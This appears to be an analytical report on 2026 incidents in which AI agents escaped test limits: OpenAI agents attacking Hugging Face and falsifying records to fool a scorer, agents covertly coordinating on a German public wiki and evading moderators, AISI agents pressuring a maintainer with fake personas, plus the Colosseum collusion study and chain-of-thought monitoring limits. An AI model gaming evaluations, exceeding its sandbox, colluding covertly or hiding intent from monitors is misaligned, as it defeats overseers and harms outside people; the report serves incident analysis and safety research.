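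The investigators could not always tell what an agent meant by a terse message, even when they had the agent's reasoning. One agent expressed concern that sharing a method might lead to a "service patch". This could mean that people would discover the method and block it, or only that the software might change. The AI classifiers also could not reliably distinguish work on falsifying records from work on tricking the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories.

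OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including, at OpenAI's request, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigation did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited word-for-word quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had contained more than 100.

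METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its investigators had a conflict of interest that rules about payment cannot remove. They did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. However, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them much more data each time, which greatly improved the investigation.

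Some of the agents in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which also did most of the analysis. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The copy of the model that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

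METR noticed no outright lies in the analysis but is not confident that it would have caught them. It did catch ordinary mistakes. For example, one chart left out a large amount of data, and an analysis agent made up differences between datasets. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check.

A model biased in favour of the agents it investigates can distort an investigation even if everything it writes is true, because people use its summaries to decide which passages to read. Anderson recommends always monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family. The same advice makes sense for investigations. Repeating a few of the twelve searches with another company's model would have shown how much the results depended on GPT-5.6 Sol.

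### The dispute over motive

In their reports, OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to pass the test, but OpenAI thinks they went to Hugging Face for solutions, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how to fool the scorer.

Several of the agents' actions fit OpenAI's explanation. On 13 May, an agent in training searched Hugging Face for a file its task required. On 8 July, agents used the new board to ask for public material on Hugging Face about OpenAI's test exercises. During the attack, they downloaded a private 731-megabyte file belonging to CyberGym, a similar test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. Most of the 100 new attackers whose reasons METR examined were also interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

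But the agents did not need to steal their flags, because they could already calculate them. Their instructions had warned that they would fail if they used any flaw other than the intended one, which gave them a reason to worry about how the scorer would judge their method. Nearly all of the agents in METR's sample were interested in the scorer. When a separate AI agent assigned each of them one main motive, it chose interest in the scorer for about 60% and interest in solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. METR and Redwood told Forlini that nearly all of the agents' effort had gone into making their flags look legitimate.

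The agents could calculate the flag, but they did not have a working attack that used the intended flaw, which would have satisfied even the strict scorer they imagined. The argument that they already had the answers is therefore weaker than it sounds. However, many agents were convinced that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to search for a working attack.

Records of earlier attempts could serve either purpose, since they might contain a working attack or show how the scorer had judged one. METR suspects that many agents in the 30% group wanted the records for something other than a solution. Its figures are rough and cover only agents that joined during the busiest hour, whose motives may have differed from those of the agents that began the search.

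The evidence favours METR's explanation of why hundreds of agents joined the attack, but OpenAI's explanation better fits the searches in May and perhaps the first requests on 8 July. A direct test would be to give new agents the correct flag, tell some that the scorer will read their transcripts and others that it won't, then see which ones look for more. OpenAI has locked away the model that drove the attack, but it could run this test on GPT-5.6 Sol.

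Leech and Fraser go further than METR and attribute a motive of "power-seeking" to two thirds of the new attackers. They base this on METR's label for a general interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. That label would also fit an agent that wanted a password only to open a locked dataset, so it is poor evidence that agents valued power for its own sake.

The disagreement affects what a company needs to protect. If agents are trying to get solutions, the company can keep those out of reach and watch for theft. But agents trying to learn how they will be judged could target any system that evaluates them, including the monitors meant to catch them.

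### Whether OpenAI's usual safeguards would have helped

For the test, OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. After the incident, it examined whether the protections in its commercial products would have changed the outcome.

One of these is auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before the agent takes them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. But it might have missed the messages on the board, because agents could post them with the ordinary permissions they had for installing software.

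OpenAI also created a test of how often models attack systems outside their task. OpenAI says this tendency "can drop over 100x" when models run with the software and instructions it uses in its products rather than the simpler instructions it uses for research. It does not give the original rate or the number of runs, and "can" suggests the reduction was not always that large.

Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs many agents. If 2% of 50,000 agents would attack an outside system, the reduction would cut their number from 1,000 to 10. In July, a single agent started the main board. The effect on a group could also be greater than this estimate, since many agents joined the attack only after seeing others succeed. OpenAI does not say whether the agents in its new test could communicate.

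These results are more informative about OpenAI's customers than about its research. The company will still need to test dangerous abilities without all its usual protections, so it needs other ways to notice when such a test goes wrong.

### Monitoring chains of thought

OpenAI's main response is to have AI models read the agents' reasoning. It plans to extend this from internal coding to all work in which a model has access to tools, including training and testing. The monitors look for problems such as deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to get around security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

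OpenAI claims that its current system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were very open in their reasoning. But OpenAI made this claim after it knew what to look for, and it does not say how many false alarms the system would have produced.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that this will work in practice, arguing that detecting a problem in one transcript is different from raising a useful alarm across millions. If a company runs a million agents a week and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff would face 1,000 false alarms a week, which would take 500 hours to review at 30 minutes each. They would soon feel pressure to dismiss alarms quickly, as the on-call staff did with a real alarm on 27 June. The new rule that staff must pause the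 activity when in doubt addresses this problem directly, but it also means that false alarms will interrupt more harmless work.

The method also depends on agents continuing to write down their thinking. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" taught them to hide their intent without stopping most of the misbehaviour. A company therefore has to use the monitor to find problems without training the model to satisfy it. Anderson warns that models may come under this pressure even when nobody applies it deliberately, and that adding another model as a grader could encourage agents to misbehave more subtly or collude against the grader.

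Companies can also apply this pressure by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some of its models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have made them much harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the reviewer's added concern. This is fairly reassuring about that case, but the accident shows that a policy against such training does not guarantee that it won't happen.

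The July agents worked hard to falsify records of their actions but showed no sign of disguising their reasoning. One wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR suggests that OpenAI's general practice of not training on chains of thought may be why the agents did not worry about who read theirs. Anderson expects the incident to appear in the text that later models learn from, so future agents may be more careful.

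Progress in AI could weaken chain-of-thought monitoring even if nobody trains models to hide anything. In *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability*, Baker calls monitoring highly effective at catching misbehaviour but warns that it may not survive larger models and new algorithms. OpenAI is relying more on chains of thought even though they may be becoming less useful, since monitors already get less information from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. This makes other methods, such as monitors that read a model's activations, more important.

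### What has changed since July

OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym on 19 July and blocked it completely the next day. It later removed the package store from the agents' research environment. On 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version that was still in use.

The company is also isolating agents more strongly, limiting their internet access and using its own models to look for weaknesses. Its new incident plan makes unauthorised coordination between agents one of the triggers for escalation, and will also set out who has the authority to stop a run. These changes address the failures of May and June more directly than new monitors do, because people had already seen the board by then. According to Axios, OpenAI delayed the release of Astra while it reviewed its safety practices.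 It released the model in September.

Outside scrutiny has developed more slowly. In late August, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. According to Küsters, the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act because the law exempts testing before a product reaches the market. As of August, neither report included the exact instructions that OpenAI gave the agents, although METR had described their main restrictions.

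## Agent messages on a public wiki, found by outside researchers

The August reports on the Hugging Face attack did not mention that other OpenAI agents had spent weeks exchanging messages on a public website. Four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, described these messages on 4 September 2026 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The site is 25 years old, and people had edited it only 20 times in the previous decade.

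### A timed test of web research

The agents had to look up facts on the web, such as wage statistics. Each task was a series of questions, usually five. In an example that Von Arx and colleagues reconstructed, the agent believed it had almost 16 minutes for the first question. It then had a break of about 43 minutes, in which it could search the web and run experiments but did not know the later questions. After the break, it had as little as 65 seconds to answer a question.

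With limits this short, knowing the questions in advance would help an agent a lot. If two agents have the same series of questions and one starts ten minutes earlier, the earlier agent can post the second question as soon as it appears, which gives the other ten extra minutes to find the answer. The agents seem to have done something like this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, quotes Larsen as saying they sent "lookahead parties".

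OpenAI meant the agents to read websites but not to write on them. They found a way to write anyway.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) says the agents were probably being tested on their hacking ability, but Von Arx and colleagues describe ordinary research tasks. This makes the wiki case harder to dismiss than the Hugging Face attack as agents following instructions to hack.

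### From lists of links to open coordination

Agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and first succeeded on DSEwiki on 24 May. Their early posts were lists of links useful for their tasks. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that a moderator noticed these posts and removed them as spam on 2 June. The moderator, probably a volunteer, is the first person known to have spotted the agents' posts, and had no reason to see them as more than a nuisance.

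Activity jumped on 16 June. Agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week, or roughly 70% of all the posts the researchers found. They began to address one another directly, asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions. These messages were clearly coordination, whereas the earlier lists could have been notes that agents left for themselves. One agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and another reported 14 minutes later that it had worked.

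The agents also tried to protect their channel. On 19 June, one noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". Others impersonated moderators or tried to tamper with the site. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik called the tampering a hacking attempt, and that OpenAI disputed this description.

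The editing stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

### Recovering deleted pages

A wiki normally shows only the latest version of a page, but its software can keep earlier versions, with the time of each edit, even after a moderator deletes the page. DSEwiki saves every edit of more than 64 characters, so Von Arx and colleagues could rebuild most of what the moderators had removed. Another wiki that the agents used saves only edits of more than 100 characters, and a few deleted pages are lost for good. OpenAI's own package store no longer has the agents' earlier messages, because the company erased them when it rebuilt the store in July.

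Edit histories also preserve the order of events, which can help distinguish agents that are coordinating from agents that just behave similarly. An agent that reports success with a trick posted minutes earlier was probably responding to the post.

Von Arx and colleagues published their data with personal information removed, so others can check much of their analysis. However, they included only posts that they believed came from agents, along with the moderators' deletions. To check whether the researchers mistook a person's edit for an agent's, readers would have to consult the original wiki.

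### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

The researchers had to attribute the posts without access to OpenAI's records. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". This is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can choose such a name on an open wiki. The agents were also willing to impersonate moderators, which is another reason not to trust the account names.

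The content of the posts is better evidence that agents in a test wrote them. The posters wrote at superhuman speed about timed questions of the kind AI companies use to train and evaluate models. Many companies use such questions, so this does not show that the agents were OpenAI's.

Network addresses narrowed the search. Seetharaman and Satter report that public server logs indicated much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other organisations. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* also mentions traffic from ChatGPT-User, a service that fetches web pages for OpenAI's products. OpenAI's documentation says this service visits pages when ordinary users ask ChatGPT a question, so a visit could have come from a member of the public, especially if someone had shared a link to the wiki.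 Some agents also disguised where they were connecting from, so the addresses don't reliably show the source of all the activity.

The timing of visits from addresses linked to OpenAI is stronger evidence that the agents were connected to the company. The first visits to the wiki came on 21 June, and the agents stopped editing the next day. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited, accounting for 30% of all the activity the researchers attribute to people at OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes browsing from OpenAI's network that looked human, which would be hard to explain if the agents had nothing to do with the company. It is less certain that OpenAI stopped the agents, because the test could have ended on schedule.

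Together, these clues were strong evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, though none was conclusive alone. A prankster could have copied OpenAI's name but would have had trouble producing thousands of plausible test messages and making them stop just after OpenAI's staff arrived. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own.

### Why the researchers think it was a different group

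Von Arx and colleagues believe that these agents were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The main reason, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, is that OpenAI had allowed the wiki agents to use the web, whereas the Hugging Face attackers had to break out of a closed environment. The two groups also had different tasks and used different channels, and most of the wiki activity ended more than two weeks before the July message board began. OpenAI also says the two cases are unrelated.

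Different agents could still have learned the same habits. OpenAI's agents first left messages in the company's package store on 12 May, a day after the first attempt to edit a public wiki. The wiki posts do not show which model wrote them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two groups shared a model or some of their training.

Mowshowitz thinks the wiki's "ZZZ" page names explain why messages on the July board began with "zz". But the prefix delayed a page's deletion on the wiki, while on the July board it moved a message up the list. Each group had its own practical reason to choose the last letter of the alphabet, so the resemblance is weak evidence that one learned from the other.

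### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI first said it could not comment on findings it had not seen. A day after publication, it acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" and described it as a case of misalignment similar to others it had disclosed. According to Gizmodo, the company said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

OpenAI did not say when it had learned about the wiki. Reuters' sources said that company officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. If Von Arx and colleagues identified the addresses correctly, some employees had seen the wiki by 21 June, more than ten weeks before the public learned of it. Both accounts could be true, because staff may have seen the messages long before senior officials learned of them. The sources also said that legal advisers and others had resisted a wider investigation.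 OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki case, but this is hard to establish. OpenAI staff had already seen another message board on the company's own servers and let the agents continue, so knowing about the problem was not enough to make staff stop them. Disclosure might have helped by bringing outside pressure.

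The rules on disclosure were also unclear. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the case. The European Commission said it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting serious security breaches and serious harm, but that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category well. Reports under the code go to regulators, not to the public.

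On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so outsiders still depend largely on the company to decide what to report.

### What outsiders cannot learn from the posts

Von Arx and colleagues did not have the agents' chains of thought, so they could see what the agents wrote to one another but not why. An agent that asked for an answer may have known that it was cheating, or it may have treated the wiki as a legitimate source. Some agents wrote about evading detection and probably knew they were cheating, but their messages are little evidence about the many others that only shared links or results.

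The posts also do not show how many agents took part. The researchers found 3,700 different names, with an average of about five posts each, but one agent could use several names, and several agents could share one. Agents that read the wiki without posting left no trace in its edit history, even if they copied answers from it. A transcript would show whether an agent had read a message and whether the message changed its answer.

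The researchers don't know whether the agents were in training or only being tested. If the agents were in training, those that used the wiki to answer more questions could have earned higher rewards, which would make later versions more likely to use it. Willison suggests that this is how agents kept finding such an obscure site. But they may have found it without this training, since copies of a model often produce the same ideas. Comparing checkpoints from before and after 16 June could help settle the question, but only OpenAI could do that.

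### Searching for other traces

The researchers found the wiki by working out where agents might leave messages. According to Willison, they asked Kimi K3, another company's model, to suggest kinds of websites, and its suggestions included early wikis. They then used a program to examine each category further. A model can help investigators guess where other models might go, although it may miss places that only agents with different training would use.

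Sudden activity on a dormant site is another useful sign. Thousands of edits in a week stand out on DSEwiki but would not on Wikipedia. Once investigators have found one group, they can search elsewhere for the same account names, task descriptions and turns of phrase.

Nolan reported on 9 September that researchers had used such searches to identify at least 12 more websites. On a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July. On text-sharing sites, they had exchanged more than 100 messages, some of them about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Without relying on any posted messages, one researcher also linked the agents to a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which had recorded tens of thousands of visits to a single news address. The same log showed the agents' queries to an FBI website with public crime figures.

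By the next day, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and much of the activity lacked independent confirmation. The volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

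Small finds are especially likely to be false matches. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 little-used wikis contain messages between a company's agents. A search that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 18 real finds and about 100 false ones. Ordinary spam programs also post quickly and repetitively, and a hobbyist's agent can write about technical tasks in the same style as a company's. Investigators therefore need evidence that a spammer or hobbyist would be unlikely to produce, such as details of a test that match posts on another site.

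Now that the case is public, people can imitate the agents, and later models may learn about the wiki from news reports. So a post that a site's own records date to June is better evidence than one that appeared after 4 September. But a search can only cover places that keep public records, so finding nothing would not show that agents had stopped communicating.

### The AI Security Institute's alert

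An operator can also notice a problem from traffic leaving its own systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did so on 28 July 2026. Its security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

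The agents had been trying to solve hacking challenges in simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The most serious actions came from an agent that proposed harmful code for a public software project and posed as several made-up people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

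Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of 43 runs (21%). Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run, out of 35 (3%).

Agents also left messages for one another, so these runs were not fully independent. One agent posted public offers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and materials it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Some of the 10 runs may have gone wrong partly because of an earlier one, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how often an isolated agent would do the same.

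Unlike the researchers who found the wiki, AISI could search the agents' transcripts once it knew that something was wrong, but it still doesn't know for certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as if agents had to break the rules to complete the task, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

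The unusual connection, not the messages between agents, triggered the alert three days after the first unsanctioned actions. Posts made through an ordinary connection to GitHub might not have stood out, since AISI allowed internet access and was not monitoring the test as it ran. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and other recent incidents. AISI now plans to monitor its tests in real time to block actions outside the task before they reach anyone.

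## Colosseum: measuring collusion by what it costs the group

The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki could read the agents' messages but could not see what the agents did with them. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built simulated workplaces where both messages and actions are visible. Because they designed the tasks, they could also calculate how well a group should have done and look for agents that gained from a shortfall. The paper first appeared in February 2026, and the latest version, from November, adds statistical tests that weaken one of its main findings.

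### A shared task with a known best result

The tasks are distributed constraint optimisation problems. In such a problem, each agent controls one or more choices, each choice has a fixed list of options, and no choice belongs to more than one agent. The group's score is a sum of smaller scores, many of which depend on the choices of several agents:

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

Here *x* stands for all the agents' choices together. For example, if two agents each pick a software ticket, one part of the score could add points when an agent is a good match for its ticket, and another could subtract points if both pick the same ticket. The agents have to talk to each other to do well because neither knows the other's skills.

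*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues) had already defined collusion for games that can run over many steps and in which agents see only part of what is happening. Nakamura and colleagues chose a simpler setting in which each agent acts once. In this setting, they can change one agent's choice and recalculate the score without running the models again, and a bad result cannot be the delayed effect of an earlier move.

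Regret is the shortfall from the best joint score:

regret = F(best choices) − F(actual choices)

The paper calls a coalition of two or more agents "Δ-collusive" if its choices leave the group at least Δ points below the best score, where Δ is any positive number the investigator picks.

### Telling collusion from incompetence

Suppose agents A, B and C can score 30 points together, of which 8 go to A, 8 to B and 14 to C. In the actual run, A and B get 11 each and C gets 2. The group scores 24, so its regret is 6. A and B gain 6 points between them, and C loses 12.

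Regret alone would not show that A and B colluded, because the group would also have scored 24 if all three agents had chosen badly and lost 2 points each.

| Outcome | A | B | C | Group score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best joint result | 8 | 8 | 14 | 30 | 0 |
| A and B profit at C's expense | 11 | 11 | 2 | 24 | 6 |
| All three choose badly | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| A and B profit without lowering the total | 11 | 11 | 8 | 30 | 0 |

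If the group keeps losing points while the same two agents keep gaining them, incompetence is an unlikely explanation. A single run is weak evidence, because careless agents sometimes gain points from a mistake. Misconduct is harder to recognise if A and B sabotage the group and lose points themselves, because the scores could then look like those of three incompetent agents. It is also harder to recognise if they take points from C without lowering the group's total, because regret would then be 0 and the coalition would not count as Δ-collusive.

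The paper's own measure of who benefits is not the gain from 8 to 11. It starts with each agent's individual regret, which is the number of extra points the agent could have got by changing its own choice while all the others stayed the same. The coalition advantage is then

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

Suppose A and B could not have improved on 11, but C could have got 5 with a different ticket. C's regret and the coalition advantage are then both 3. But if A and B had taken all the good tickets, so that C could get no more than 2, both would be 0. A coalition can therefore go undetected under this formula if it leaves the other agents nothing better to choose. Comparing each agent's points with what it gets in an honest run would avoid this problem.

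Agents may also care about both the group and the coalition. Nakamura and colleagues describe this with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

(1 − λ) × group score + λ × coalition's score

In the example, the best joint result is worth 30 − 14λ to A and B, and the collusive one is worth 24 − 2λ. These are equal when λ is 0.5, so A and B would collude only if they gave more than half the weight to their own points. Researchers influence λ through the prompt and estimate it from the agents' behaviour, since the models don't calculate it. If the prompt gives the coalition's score no weight but the agents act as if it mattered, Nakamura and colleagues call this emergent, or unprompted, collusion.

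### Tickets, hospitals and meetings

The researchers used three simulated workplaces:

- **Jira**, named after a program for managing software projects. Each agent picks one ticket. Everyone can see a ticket's priority and the skills and effort it requires, but each agent's own skills and free hours are private.
- **Hospital**, where patients pass through departments such as triage, radiology and surgery. Most of the agents run a department and its queue, while another, the provisioner, moves scarce supplies to where they are needed.
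- **Meeting**, where agents have to agree on who attends which meetings without creating conflicts in their schedules.

The agents first take turns posting messages, then make their choices. In most experiments, all the agents in a group ran the same model.

The main experiment tested 19 models in Jira under three conditions. In the control condition, all the agents shared one public channel. In the unprompted condition, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, which the prompt described in the same way as the public one. In the prompted condition, the researchers told the two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and had to maximise its joint reward. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated the messages from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (collusion is central to the discussion).

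### What the private channel changed

| Change from the control condition | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The instruction to collude clearly had an effect. The evidence that the private channel alone had one is much weaker, because 19 coin tosses would produce 11 or more heads about a third of the time. The channel raised the coalition advantage by an average of 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so it may have had no effect on the agents' choices. The message rating rose by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71), which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

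*Colosseum* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of an April talk about the work, said that most models are "susceptible to collusion" when they have a secret channel. The November tests support this for what agents write, but not for what they do.

The messages may also show less collusion than the rating suggests. A rating of 2 stands for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so an average rise of half a point need not mean much. The paper illustrates unprompted collusion with a message from a classroom version of Jira. An agent tells its partner which poster job it is taking and suggests another for the partner, so that they "avoid duplicates and cover more ground", which a helpful colleague could also have written. By contrast, an agent in the prompted condition proposes to keep nudging the others towards the posters "so we stay clear of the heavy poster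 work".

The rating may also depend on how much the agents write. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short messages, and its rating did not change when it had a private channel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote much longer messages, and its rating rose. The control condition had no private messages to rate, so some of the increase might come from giving two agents a place to discuss their plans.

Nakamura and colleagues checked the ratings against those of three people, who each read 36 transcripts. GPT-5.4 agreed with the consensus on whether collusion had occurred about as well as an individual person did (0.63 against 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). It agreed less well than a person did on whether agents had tried to tamper with the decisions of others (0.42 against 0.66). This difference was not statistically significant, but 36 transcripts are too few to rule out a substantial real difference.

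The best evidence of unprompted collusion in actions comes from GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers expanded its test from 10 versions of the task to 50 and found that the private channel raised the coalition advantage by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). They chose this model because it had shown a large effect in the first test, and they call the result exploratory. If the 50 versions include the original 10, the estimate is probably too high. Larger models generally showed less of this effect than smaller ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a consistently low coalition advantage even when told to collude.

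### Collusion on paper and its reverse

An agent's messages may not match its actions in two ways. In what Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper", agents plan in their messages to collude but then make choices that do not benefit the coalition. In hidden collusion, their choices benefit the coalition but their messages look harmless.

Kimi K2 Instruct is the clearest example of collusion on paper. Its agents' messages got high ratings for collusion, but the coalition gained little. Other agents might have taken the good tickets first, so the researchers let the coalition choose before everyone else. It still did not do significantly better. The agents had better options and did not take them, which suggests that they were bad at carrying out their plan. The experiment gives no sign that they decided against it.

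According to slides for a talk on *Colosseum* by Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, coalitions did better with a simple instruction to maximise their joint reward than with longer instructions that called for deception. The judge also detected less collusion with the simple instruction.

Other researchers have found that models' actions do not always match their words in competitive games. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models readily break public promises when they would gain from it. But the researchers wrote those promises, so the models were not breaking promises they had made themselves. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents made a private plan, announced what they would do, and then acted. When they broke an announcement, they had usually planned to do so, in over 90% of cases under the conditions with the most deception. An agent's private plan may therefore be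 a better guide to its actions than its messages to others, including messages to a partner on a private channel.

Hidden collusion is harder to establish. GPT-4.1 mini may be an example, since its coalition advantage rose while its message rating rose by only 0.13. The paper's other main example is Gemini 2.5 Flash. With ten versions of the task, however, a single model's advantage could easily be due to chance. The advantage may also not reflect collusion, because two agents with a private channel can avoid picking the same ticket, which lowers their own regret, without intending to harm the others.

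A monitor that reads only messages would flag Kimi K2 Instruct's unsuccessful plans and might miss GPT-4.1 mini's gains. A monitor that sees only actions would catch those gains but miss the failed plans, even though a more capable model might succeed with them. Operators need the messages to see what agents are attempting and the scores to see whether it is working. Across the 19 models, Nakamura and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two, so a high reading on one is a poor reason to skip checking the other.

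### Different aims, persuasion and networks

In Hospital, the researchers gave each coalition one of three aims: to benefit itself without harming the group's score, to benefit itself regardless of the harm, or to damage the group even at its own expense. The results depended heavily on whether the coalition included the provisioner. The table shows the group's regret on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Coalition's aim | With the provisioner | Departments only |
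|---|---|---|
| Benefit itself without harming the group | 0.04–0.09 | close to normal |
| Benefit itself regardless | 0.04–0.09 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Damage the group | 0.16–0.30 | 0.13–0.20 for GPT models, 0.07 for Kimi K2 Instruct |

Regret of 0.04–0.09 was also normal for honest groups. Coalitions that controlled the supplies could usually favour themselves without visibly harming the hospitals, like A and B in the last row of the earlier table, so someone who watched only the group's total would have noticed nothing. Departments that tried to benefit covertly without the provisioner mostly failed, and their own regret was between 0.20 and 0.32.

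The researchers also had coalitions in Jira try three ways of persuading other agents: presenting bad choices as helpful, claiming to be in charge, and offering favours in return. Their detailed figures cover three models, three communication networks and these three tactics. The coalition's average regret was lower with persuasion than without it in only 13 of the 27 combinations. This does not support the broader claim they report, that persuasion significantly reduced the coalition's regret for every model in most of the networks tested.

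Picking the most successful tactic for each model and network after the fact gives an improvement in 8 of 9 cases, but this adds little support for the claim, because the best of three tactics would beat the control about three times in four even if persuasion had no effect. Claims of authority and offers of favours sometimes backfired, with regret up to 2.65 and 2.77 times its level without persuasion, respectively. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to colluders who went after the same ticket and got in each other's way.

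In Meeting, dishonest agents repeatedly claimed that another agent was away all week. The more agents repeated the claim, the more the others believed it, but the group's score often fell less than the level of belief would suggest. When each dishonest agent lied about a different victim, fewer agents believed the lies but the score fell further. Agents rejected such lies more easily when they could reach one another directly or through one other agent, because they could check the claim with others.

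### Where the measure works

To calculate regret, an investigator needs to know the best possible score. The researchers either found it by trying every combination of choices or knew it from how they had built the task. A computer can quickly check the million combinations possible with six agents and ten tickets, but 20 agents and 20 tickets give more than 10²⁶, which is too many to check.

When nobody can calculate the best possible score, Nakamura and colleagues suggest using the score from normal operation instead. Regret then measures how far the group falls below its normal score. If honest groups in the earlier example typically score 26, the outcome of 24 has a regret of 2 instead of 6, which could be ordinary variation between runs. And if the agents were already colluding in the reference runs, regret would not reveal it.

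Regret also leaves out any harm that the group's score does not include. If agents successfully cheat on a test together, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July 2026, their recorded score goes up and their regret goes down. Regret falls in the same way when pricing agents raise their joint profit by overcharging customers outside the group, which is why the profit index for markets counts a high joint profit as a sign of collusion. Regret is better suited to teams whose score reflects what the operator wants, but where some members might take advantage of the others.

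Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out memory and delayed effects. An agent that does a partner a favour today in exchange for one next week would seem to act against its own interest in the first task and against the group's in the second.

### Whether the test provokes the collusion

Giving two agents a private channel may itself suggest that they should work as a pair. If so, the experiment measures how models respond to a hint rather than how they behave in ordinary use. Nakamura and colleagues reply that the control condition used the same task and instructions, that they picked the two agents at random, and that nothing in the description of the channel encouraged collusion. They use the channel to represent the various private routes that agents might find, and don't assume that every real system has a secret channel.

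The control is good evidence against the objection that the agents colluded because of instructions in the prompt. But it shows only that the channel caused the change in messages, and the channel could have done so by acting as a hint to collude.

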